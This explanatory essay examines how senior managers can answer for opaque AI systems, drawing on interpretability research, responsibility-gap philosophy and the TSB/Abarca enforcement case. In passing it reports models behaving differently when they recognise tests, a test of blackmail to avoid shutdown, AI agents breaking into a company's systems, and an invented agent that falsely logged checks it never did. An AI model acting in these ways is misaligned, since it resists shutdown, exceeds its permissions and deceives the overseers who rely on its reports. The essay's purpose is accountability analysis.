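# Senior managers' accountability for AI systems that even their developers cannot explain, and developers' power to raise concerns

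## Why a manager of an opaque AI system depends on what developers say

Companies that build or use AI systems usually put a senior manager in charge of the important ones. This person is at or near the top of the organisation and has authority to approve, restrict or stop a system. Senior managers have always answered for things they could not have made themselves. The head of an airline does not design engines, but when a turbine blade fails, somebody at the engine maker can usually work out why and prove it. When a large AI model of 2026 fails, often nobody can do this, including the people who trained it. Such a system is opaque, which means its developers can observe and test its behaviour but cannot fully explain why it behaves as it does.

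The manager of an opaque system relies on test results, logs and the judgement of developers who have spent months watching it. Much of that judgement is unwritten, so the manager learns of it only if a developer decides to speak. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" when they discuss whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for a system they know only in this way. The practical difficulty begins earlier, with how developers make the models.

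### Training a model without writing its rules

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so if a payroll program underpays someone, an engineer can find the line of code that caused the error. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, has no such line because it is a network of simulated neurons. A number sets the strength of each connection between neurons, and the largest models have trillions of these numbers, called parameters or weights.

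Training starts with a network of random numbers. The network predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a piece of text, a program compares the prediction with the real one, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then usually add a stage called reinforcement learning, which adjusts the numbers to make answers that score well on some measure more likely. People choose the text, the layout of the network and the scoring, but not the numbers themselves. This is why models are said to be "grown, not built", a saying that opens Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide to the subject.

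Developers understand every step of the mathematics but cannot explain how the assembled network comes to do what it does. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) centres on this puzzle. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once compared it to understanding aviation at the level of the Wright brothers while routinely flying 747s.

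Developers test their models extensively, but no company can put a model in every situation it will meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers therefore rely on proxies: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of the model in real use, and other AI systems that try to provoke bad behaviour. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) retells an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers ran 100 scenarios built to tempt the model into misbehaving. It misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. The researchers then found patterns in its internal activity that seemed to carry this suspicion and suppressed them. Suppressing some of these patterns raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8 or 9%, though in most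 settings it stayed between 0 and 5%. Suppressing random patterns had no such effect. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and noted that even the altered model did no worse than its predecessor. Still, a manager who had seen only the first result would not have known that misbehaviour could rise when these patterns were suppressed.

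Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were informative, but nobody could tell from them how large the gap would be for the next model, or in which direction.

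### Three kinds of opacity

People call AI systems "black boxes" for several reasons, which need different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three of these reasons in a 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*.

One cause of opacity is secrecy. A company keeps its model and data to itself for commercial advantage or to stop people gaming the system. A regulator with legal powers can get past this, and so can a senior manager inside the company, but a manager at a bank that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to. Another cause is readers' lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, and most board members cannot read a technical evaluation. Training helps, and so does hiring someone who can explain the material.

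The last kind of opacity remains even after full disclosure: experts can see every number in the system and still not understand what the numbers mean together. A learning algorithm reaches its results by adjusting a vast number of quantities at once, and nothing in that process ensures that the outcome can be broken down into steps a human could follow.

Managers easily confuse this last kind with secrecy, because "we cannot see inside" is a natural way to describe both. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) distinguishes the two. A customer who reaches a model over the internet can observe only the text they send and the text they get back. Whoever holds the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer, but lacks a finished science for making sense of it. Henry compares this to the study of a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram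 since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

Secrecy and lack of skill are ordinary management problems, and a manager who uses either as an excuse for not understanding an AI system has usually failed to ask for an explanation. Systems too complex for even experts to understand pose a special problem, because no one can give the manager that explanation.

### How much developers can explain at the end of 2026

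Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside models. It has produced real discoveries, but researchers have narrowed their ambitions. Early researchers hoped to match each neuron to one concept, and failed. In 2023, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, they had more success matching combinations of neurons to concepts, including one that seemed to stand for God. Over the next two years, much of this became less clear. Different teams mapped concepts in the same model and got different results, and the combination that had seemed to stand for God turned out to respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection to God.

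Two leading laboratories have since shifted their interpretability research towards practical goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower practical problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models completely, but a year after the DeepMind post, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic builds monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

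A manager may soon see the output of such a translation tool in a briefing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in plain English. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly. Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model had registered that it was in a test but had not written this anywhere in the transcript. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings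 by other methods.

Even a correct label for a component of a model can mislead. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model the colour of grass and found two internal components that both responded to "green" and looked alike by the standard descriptions. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect, because it dealt with the numerical codes that web designers use for green. The researchers then assembled ten groups of lookalike components and had an AI model pick out the one in each group that drove the behaviour. On a scale where 0 is perfect and blind guessing would average 0.5, the standard descriptions scored about 0.45 and the best new method scored 0.355. The same problem arose in a test of whether a model would use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Of several components related to desperation, only one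 produced blackmail when the researchers amplified it.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one open model that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI put the interpretable share at about 1.7%. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that short descriptions fit neurons well and that neurons' behaviour is predictable. Some people at OpenAI greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic moment. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*,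 thought it important work but pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, and that nothing in the essay shows interpretability is about to be solved.

A manager seems to understand an opaque AI system even less than its developers do. Knowing what most of its neurons do is useful but doesn't fully explain why the system behaved as it did, just as knowing most employees' jobs doesn't fully explain a large company's actions. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a July 2026 survey, describes existing explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than the high-level abilities people care about.

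Developers may be losing an easier way to understand their models, which is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, investigators had little evidence besides what the agents had written, according to Henry. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and worries that people will catch less by reading outputs as models do more of their work without writing it out.

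Better tools will not end the manager's dependence on the developers either, at least not soon. Reading a model's internals requires access to the weights and a specialist who knows which of two "green" components to rely on. The manager receives only that specialist's opinion, if the specialist offers one.

### Speaking up, keeping quiet and checking anyway

*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify decisions to someone who can impose consequences. For example, a hospital's medical director is accountable to the board when the board can ask why a ward stayed open during an outbreak of infection and dismiss the director if the answer is poor. The director has to give good reasons for the decision, but does not have to know how every machine on the ward works.

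*Internal voice* means employees raising problems, doubts or objections inside the organisation, as when a nurse tells the ward manager that two drugs come in nearly identical vials. *Silence* means withholding a relevant concern, from fear or because speaking seems useless. A nurse who says nothing about the vials after seeing a colleague get the worst shifts for complaining is silent in this sense. A nurse who hasn't noticed the vials is uninformed rather than silent, and the difference matters when a company tries to find out why nobody reported a problem.

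*Whistleblowing* is disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A nurse who reports repeated drug mix-ups to the health inspectorate, the press or the public is an external whistleblower. A report to the hospital's own compliance office can also be whistleblowing, so the term overlaps with internal voice. An *independent check* is a control that works even if no employee speaks up, such as a monthly count of controlled drugs by a pharmacist from another site. Managers need such checks as well because developers can be wrong or miss things. But somebody has to decide what to check, and with a new AI system the first hint often comes from a developer who noticed something strange.

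### From a developer's observation to a manager's decision

For that hint to do any good, five things have to happen in order:

1. A developer sees something odd.
2. The developer judges it worth raising.
3. The developer tells someone.
4. The warning reaches a person with authority.
5. That person acts.

In an invented case, an insurer plans to release an AI agent on Friday to handle claims. On Tuesday a developer, Dana, reads the logs of 400 trial runs. In eleven of them the agent recorded that it had checked the claimant's documents when it had never opened them.

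Dana could easily have left the logs unopened. The agent reached the right decision in all eleven cases, the dashboard shows them in green, and nobody is responsible for reading the logs of successful runs.

Or Dana looks at the records and blames a logging fault. With a payroll program, an afternoon's work would settle the question. Here Dana has eleven strange records, no mechanism to point to, and a colleague who says models do that sometimes. Opacity probably does the most damage at this point, because engineers are used to having to explain a fault before they feel entitled to complain about it.

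Suppose Dana does think it is serious. The last person to hold up a release moved to another team soon afterwards, and nobody said why, so Dana keeps quiet.

A developer might report a concern to the team lead, who describes it in the weekly summary as "minor logging anomalies, under review". The senior manager reads that line along with thirty others.

Finally, suppose Dana's own note reaches the manager unchanged. The manager asks what causes the behaviour and hears that nobody knows. The manager mistakes the lack of an explanation for evidence that there is no problem, and approves the release.

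Customers get the same agent on Friday in every version, but the company would need a different fix for each. A confidential hotline might have helped in the version where Dana was afraid, but not in the one where nobody opened the logs.

Long chains are also weaker than they look. If each of the five links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 59% of the oddities would lead to action. In practice the links are not independent, because developers will soon raise fewer warnings if they see a manager fail to act on some.

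## Deciding whether anyone can fairly answer for the system

Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses a family's claim after a house fire, and investigators never find out why. The manager who approved the agent tells the board, "I could not have known." The board needs a way to tell whether this is true or just an excuse. Some philosophers think such statements are often true, and that nobody is to blame for the harm certain machines cause.

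### The responsibility-gap argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with machines that do not learn. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Matthias reasons that instructions (or, for candles, common knowledge) let users predict what a product will do, which gives them control and therefore responsibility. Occasionally nobody has enough control. If a Mars rover falls into a hole while a technician is steering it through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the cost.

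Matthias argued that learning machines make such cases common:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. For some things that learning systems do, neither the makers nor the users have this knowledge and control.
3. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for those things.

Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait, because the lifts had adjusted their own program since leaving the factory. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias adds that good statistics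 do not solve this problem, since knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against a particular failure.

Unlike the lifts, most language models have weights that developers fix before release, so a manager can at least test the same model that customers will use. But Matthias's argument also relies on the opacity of neural networks, and that part applies fully to language models.

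Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to a weapon that chooses its own targets and does something for which a human soldier would face a war crimes trial. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They are to blame if they were negligent, but not if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it learned to act in ways they could not predict. Blaming them then would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
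- **The commanding officer.** An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once the weapon really selects its own targets, because the officer no longer controls the decision.
- **The machine.** Blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral and legal practices. Sparrow concluded instead that it is wrong to use weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible. Having a human approve each attack does not entirely solve the problem. A fighter pilot may rely on an AI system to label aircraft as friend or foe, and is then only as well informed as the labels are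 accurate. A senior manager reading a summary of test results is in much the same position.

Sparrow's argument is weakest in its treatment of the officer. Sparrow concedes that if autonomy only means unpredictability, the artillery comparison may be close enough. Unpredictability is the manager's problem with a language model, whether or not machines can make real choices. A manager who knows that a system is unpredictable has important information for deciding whether to release it.

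### Blame for the decision to release

A driver too drunk to brake in time cannot avoid the crash at that moment, but is still to blame because they chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, since they trace the blame back to an earlier point when the person had control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) apply this reasoning to a car company in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, is culpable for the results. They find it more controversial to say the same of developers, who have less power over such decisions.

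In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It is probably the main point for managers, who decide whether a model talks to customers at all, even though they rarely control what it writes in a given conversation.

Tracing can prove too much, however. If releasing a system without a full explanation of it were always culpable, every release of a large language model would be culpable, and the word would no longer distinguish careful managers from reckless ones. The manager must also have been negligent, which means failing to take the care that a competent person would have taken. (The legal standard of reasonable steps asks a similar question.)

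A manager can be negligent without having foreseen the exact failure. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that executives who plead ignorance of what their subordinates did are negligent if they should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. An oil executive who rewards crews for finishing early does not need to know which safety procedure they will skip. Similarly, nobody can predict which false sentence a language model will write, but any competent manager knows that it will write some.

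Some harms will occur despite competent care. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, consider this tolerable. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if builders have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes an agreed standard of care, which broadly exists among engineers for bridges but does not exist for AI. They also worry that leaving the standard to engineers would allow a profession to judge itself. Partly for this reason, courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence.

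So Matthias seems to be right about some cases, though fewer than the argument suggests. How many depends on how much care is reasonable to demand, and that will change as testing improves.

### Answering and paying without being to blame

After a harm, people want an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it will not happen again, as well as someone to blame. A manager who is not to blame can still provide the first three. The board can ask a manager to justify an approval without first deciding that the approval was wrong, and the manager may give a good answer.

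The law can also make a company pay for harm even if no one proves that anyone was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse this no-fault liability with responsibility in general. It compensates victims who could never have proved negligence, but it does less to make companies careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a rich company can simply pay, and that risky conduct goes unpunished until it causes harm that someone can prove.

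In their view there are four responsibility gaps, which need different remedies:

| Gap | What is missing | What helps | What does not close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Tracing the harm to a careless decision | No-fault compensation; an explanation that arrives only after the harm |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to each other | Users and managers who understand the system's limits and their own part in its use | Compensation; punishing one person |
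| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can demand from a public body | Officials who can explain the system themselves | Technical explanations that stay with a private contractor |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | Training, authority and a working culture that supports caution | Liability that begins only once harm has occurred |

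A doctor who cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system found cancer leaves a gap in moral accountability, even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody is to blame. Several American states had a gap in public accountability when private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. A technology manager who believes that their only job is to improve the product, and that its effects on privacy are somebody else's concern, leaves a gap in active responsibility.

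Better interpretability tools would help with some of this, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider them neither sufficient nor always necessary. A few experts might explain a failure months later, too late to have prevented it. But someone who knows that a system is opaque and where it tends to fail can already be responsible for deciding where to use it.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, offer a bolder reply to Sparrow. They argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Companies do something similar when they make a named senior manager responsible for an AI system. Such an agreement can oblige a person to explain, resign or pay, but it cannot make them culpable, because agreeing to take the blame does not make someone careless.

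### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Even with ordinary technology, it can be hard to say who is responsible for what a large organisation does. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands", because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways. The usual solutions are to hold either the person at the top or everyone collectively responsible. Thompson rejected both and preferred to ask what each person caused, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

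The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea of many hands to computers in 1996. It is one of the four barriers to accountability she described, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) summarise. The other three are that developers can treat bugs as a fact of life, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can own software without being liable for it. Opaque models strengthen the excuse about bugs in particular, because "models do that sometimes" is often true and sounds better than admitting a mistake.

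In later work, Thompson gives a good answer to another common excuse, "If I hadn't approved it, someone else would have." If this excuses one person, it excuses every possible replacement too, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson also recommends describing the failure precisely. It may be impossible to find who is responsible for "the harm the model caused" but easy to find who cancelled the second round of tests.

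An organisation can also avoid the problem of many hands by blaming the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. The legal process focused on the operator on board, who could have intervened and did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this answer is too simple. The operator may have been careless, but Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests to attract technology companies, so they also had decisions to explain.

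A named senior manager can be a crumple zone too, despite having more power than the junior employee who might otherwise take the blame. Suppose the chief executive has already announced the launch date, the manager has no budget for further tests, and the only information available is a dashboard of green lights. The manager's signature would then provide very little assurance about the system, but it would help shield the chief executive from blame.

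One possible way to avoid this is Thompson's proposal that organisations name overseers responsible for the organisation's *design*, who watch for flaws in how it works and correct them or recommend corrections. If overseers neglect this task, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the eventual disaster. Thompson thinks it isn't enough to add this duty to an existing executive's job. Overseers need both independence and knowledge, and these can conflict because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation.

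The manager named as accountable for an AI system should answer for how the company tests, limits, monitors and stops the model, rather than for every sentence the model writes. The manager must be able to change these arrangements and refuse a release. People above and below the manager who made their own decisions should keep their share of responsibility. Schulzke's reply to Sparrow, *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly considers responsibility across the whole military chain of command.

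### Matching accountability to control

In *Taming Artificial Intelligence* (*Academy of Management Review*, 2026), Grote, Parker and Crowston argue that organisations reduce the risks of AI when the people accountable for a system also control it. They define control as understanding what is happening and being able to influence it in predictable ways. People with control can prevent harm, but they may act out of self-interest unless accountability gives them a reason to prevent it. People who are accountable but lack control are helpless. The two problems often occur together, because people in control can push accountability onto people who have no control.

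Under the theory, accountability depends on how hard the system is to control. If users can understand a system and overrule it, they should answer for the results, and developers should answer for making that understanding and control possible. If users cannot follow the system but developers can still set its limits, the developers are accountable. With the most complex and adaptive systems, developers have only partial control, which they exercise through intensive testing, monitoring and an "operating envelope". For example, a face recognition system trained on well-lit photographs might be allowed to judge only well-lit photographs. If developers cannot get even partial control, senior management is accountable. Grote and colleagues have in mind companies that push developers to the limits of their abilities without adequate safeguards, or that do not enable them to raise concerns.

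People partly choose how much control they have over an AI system. Teams building chatbots for a competition run by Amazon mostly used scripted rules instead of language models, because they wanted conversations to stay within acceptable limits. Researchers and a public health agency designing a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool chose a model that everyone involved could understand, though a far more complex one would have been slightly more accurate. Grote and colleagues want developers, users and their managers to negotiate such choices throughout a system's life, sharing information and trying to see the problem from each other's side.

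Senior managers usually understand a model less than its developers do and cannot adjust its behaviour as a developer can. The best argument for still holding them accountable is that they decide how much time the developers get, what the model may be used for, and whether to release it. The theory is consistent if it limits their accountability to those decisions, but extending it to everything the model does would create the mismatch between accountability and control that the theory warns against.

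Another difficulty is how the theory sorts systems. Its summary table puts large trained systems that no longer change in the middle group, for which developers are accountable, and reserves the top group for systems that keep learning. A typical language model has fixed weights, so it would fall in the middle group even though its developers cannot explain it. A company that followed the table literally could hold developers accountable for a system they have very little control over. The reasoning in the rest of the paper is a better guide because it treats opacity itself as a loss of control.

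The theory is also largely untested, and its authors present its main claims as propositions for future research, though they cite some relevant findings. Accountability causes less stress when people have more freedom in how they do their work, and it reduces biases in decisions only when people understand those biases. The second finding suggests that threatening managers with consequences will not by itself improve their decisions about a system they do not understand. The hope that powerful companies will give up control once they see the benefits of cooperation has less support. Negotiated, shared accountability could also easily recreate the problem of many hands unless someone still has to sign off.

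### One release with and without a warning

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain wants a language model to answer customers' questions about their medicines. Ruth, the senior manager, has the authority to refuse. Her team runs 20,000 simulated conversations, outside pharmacists review a sample of them, and twelve branches try the model for six weeks. Before approving it, Ruth bars the model from changing prescriptions, arranges for pharmacists to read some of its conversations every day, and makes sure staff can switch it off at any hour.

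Four months later, a customer who is about to fly overseas asks the model when to take a blood thinner. The customer follows its advice to take two doses together and is hospitalized with severe bleeding. The model's answers to thousands of similar questions had been correct, and nobody can explain this one.

Matthias's argument implies that nobody is to blame, since nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular answer. Sparrow's reasoning about programmers and commanders supports the same conclusion. It might also be a reason not to use the model at all, although Sparrow's rule concerns killing in war, and applying it to pharmacies would need a separate defence.

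The negligence reply is about Ruth's approval instead. Wrong advice about doses is a *kind* of mistake she should have expected. She did expect it, so she limited the model and had pharmacists check its conversations. Someone might argue that she should have sent all questions about blood thinners to a pharmacist, but people can settle that disagreement about reasonable care without knowing how the model works. If her precautions were as good as a competent manager's would have been, she is not to blame.

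Ruth still has to answer for the decision. The customer and the board can ask what she tested, why she thought it was enough, and what she has changed since. "We don't know why the model said it" can be part of her answer, but not all of it. The chain can compensate the customer whether or not anyone was at fault. On the theory of Grote and colleagues, Ruth controlled the conditions of release and used that control well. If the chain dismissed her to calm the press, it would be using her as a crumple zone.

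In a version of this case with one fact changed, a developer called Imran wrote to Ruth ten days before the approval. He reported that in three simulated conversations about travel, the model had told customers to double a dose. He could not say why, and he could not make it happen again. Ruth read the message and did nothing.

The model is the same and just as opaque, but Ruth is now to blame. Matthias's argument no longer excuses her, because it depends on her not knowing the relevant facts. She knew the model might give this advice, even though she did not know why. She could easily have prevented the harm by sending questions about travel to a pharmacist until someone had looked into the problem. Even under Sparrow's argument, people who use a system despite a known limitation take on responsibility for it. She is also to blame under the theory of aligned control and accountability, because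 she had the authority and the information and used neither. The compensation stays the same, so a company that looked only at what it had to pay would see no difference between the two cases.

Her fault is ignoring the warning, which is different from weighing it and being wrong. If she had asked two specialists to investigate and had sensibly restricted the model, but the bad advice had still got through, her position would be close to the original one. Whoever judges her should also look at the other warnings she received that month, because the message that stands out after an accident may have arrived among fifty that turned out to be unimportant.

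Ruth could still have been to blame if Imran had never written, because ignorance is an excuse, as Thompson says, only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Suppose Imran had seen the same three conversations but kept quiet because Ruth had humiliated the last developer who tried to delay a release. Ruth would not have known about the problem, and her approval file would look the same as in the original case. She would still bear much of the blame, since her own conduct kept the warning from her. To find this out, the board would have to learn what Imran saw and why he said nothing.

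## Naming the senior manager and defining reasonable care

Ruth's board knew whom to ask, but after a failure many companies cannot agree on which executive was responsible for the system. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to connect bank failures with decisions by particular executives. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which is now the most developed model of personal accountability for people who run large companies. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

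### How the British regime works

Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. A firm needs a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a senior management role. It must also write a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and keep a map of how these fit together, so that there is already a record of who was in charge of what if something goes wrong.

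If something goes wrong, a regulator can use the *duty of responsibility*. It has to prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where this happened; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament first passed a harsher version that would have required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps. It replaced this in 2016, so the regulator must now prove that they did not.

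A regulator can also use the conduct rules, which govern the manager's own behaviour. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and compliant with regulation. They may delegate, but only to suitable people whose work they continue to oversee, and they must disclose anything a regulator would reasonably expect to know. A manager who breaks these rules can face a public reprimand, an unlimited fine or a ban from the industry.

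Both cases depend heavily on what counts as "reasonable steps". Under the FCA's guidance, the test is what a competent manager would have done in that role at that time, without hindsight. Under this test, which is close to the philosophers' test of negligence, a manager can be in charge during a disaster without having broken the rules.

### Why there is no senior manager for AI

The regulators have not created a separate AI role. The manager already responsible for lending is also responsible for an AI system used for loans, while the heads of technology and risk are responsible for their own parts of it. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, gave part of the reasoning in a 2022 speech, *AI: Moving from fear to trust*, when she said that treating AI systems as agents in their own right could take accountability away from firms. A separate AI manager might have a similar effect inside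 a firm if the head of lending came to see bad automated loans as someone else's responsibility.

The PRA took this approach to the financial risks of climate change in 2019, when it told banks to give responsibility for them to an existing senior manager. But banks must also appoint a whistleblowers' champion, so the regulators do sometimes want one person to look after a concern that affects the whole firm.

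Firms like the present arrangement. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants at its meetings in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. Several thought that the traditional way of checking a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, no longer worked for the most complex systems, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits. The trade association techUK, writing about the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* of July 2026, also supported keeping the existing rules, including senior managers' accountability.

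Regulated firms understandably prefer familiar rules to new ones, so their support is weak evidence that customers are safe. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the government and regulators were "not doing enough" and criticised them for waiting to see what happened, according to the law firm BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators' Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance a senior manager should have before relying on an AI system. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the committee in October that the regulator would make full use of its existing powers before asking for more, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

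### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The best guide to what "reasonable steps" means for a manager who cannot personally inspect a complicated system is the British bank TSB's failed computer migration in 2018, although it did not involve AI. In April that year, TSB moved its 5.2 million customers from computers run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform failed, and customers had trouble using the website, the app, the telephone service and all 550 branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million people, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

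The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out what Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had done. He was clearly responsible for the migration. His written responsibilities included designing and managing it, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that it would cause "operational instability". He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, which was building the platform and would run it. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, and Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm before he joined TSB.

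SABIS in turn relied on 85 suppliers with which TSB had no direct contract, and it considered four of them critical. On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the migration, SABIS asked those four to confirm that they were ready. Three replied by the next day, and SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was comfortable. A few tests remained, but SABIS did not expect them to raise concerns. The last of the four replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up the option of staying on a copy of the Lloyds system.

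All but one of these confirmations came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. The PRA described them as to some extent "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca did not ask for an updated letter when the remaining tests were complete. He also did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically or simply collected them.

On 17 April he signed a statement for the board that included one paragraph on SABIS. "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon," he wrote. The board met the next day with a 972-page memorandum on whether to go ahead. SABIS's letter was in an online evidence store but not in the board's papers, so directors would not have seen its caveats even if they had read all the papers.

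TSB had earlier reasons to doubt SABIS. It had moved a few services to the new platform in advance, including its mobile app and cash machines, and every move had run into problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects that caused them and that recovery had been too slow. The same month the board heard that TSB still could not tell what risks SABIS's suppliers posed. TSB nevertheless did not formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

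The PRA concluded that Abarca had broken the rule requiring him to take reasonable steps to ensure that his part of the business complied with regulations, in this case those on outsourcing. It set the fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB had already paid the PRA £18.9 million.

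Such cases are rare. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) identifies Abarca's case as the PRA's first action against anyone for breaking the conduct rules specific to senior managers, seven years after the regime began. The two regulators had fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but under a rule that also binds more junior staff. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* cites FCA figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, so the low number of fines does not mean that the regulators took no interest. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable, and managers have few other decisions to learn from.

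### What Abarca's case implies for a manager of an opaque model

The PRA fined Abarca for relying too heavily on what other people told him about the system, when he had reason and time to question it. It did not fine him for failing to find faults in the software. The immediate causes of the breakdown were mostly errors in configuration, capacity and coding, which a chief information officer would not normally discover in person.

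A manager who buys a language model is in a similar position. Suppose a bank's supplier writes that its model is ready to advise customers about debt, that a few safety tests will finish next week, and that it expects no problems. The manager does not need to understand the model's weights to ask:

- Which tests have you finished, on exactly the version we will use, and what were the results?
- Which tests are outstanding, and will you write again when you have the results?
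- If another company did some of the testing, who checked its work?
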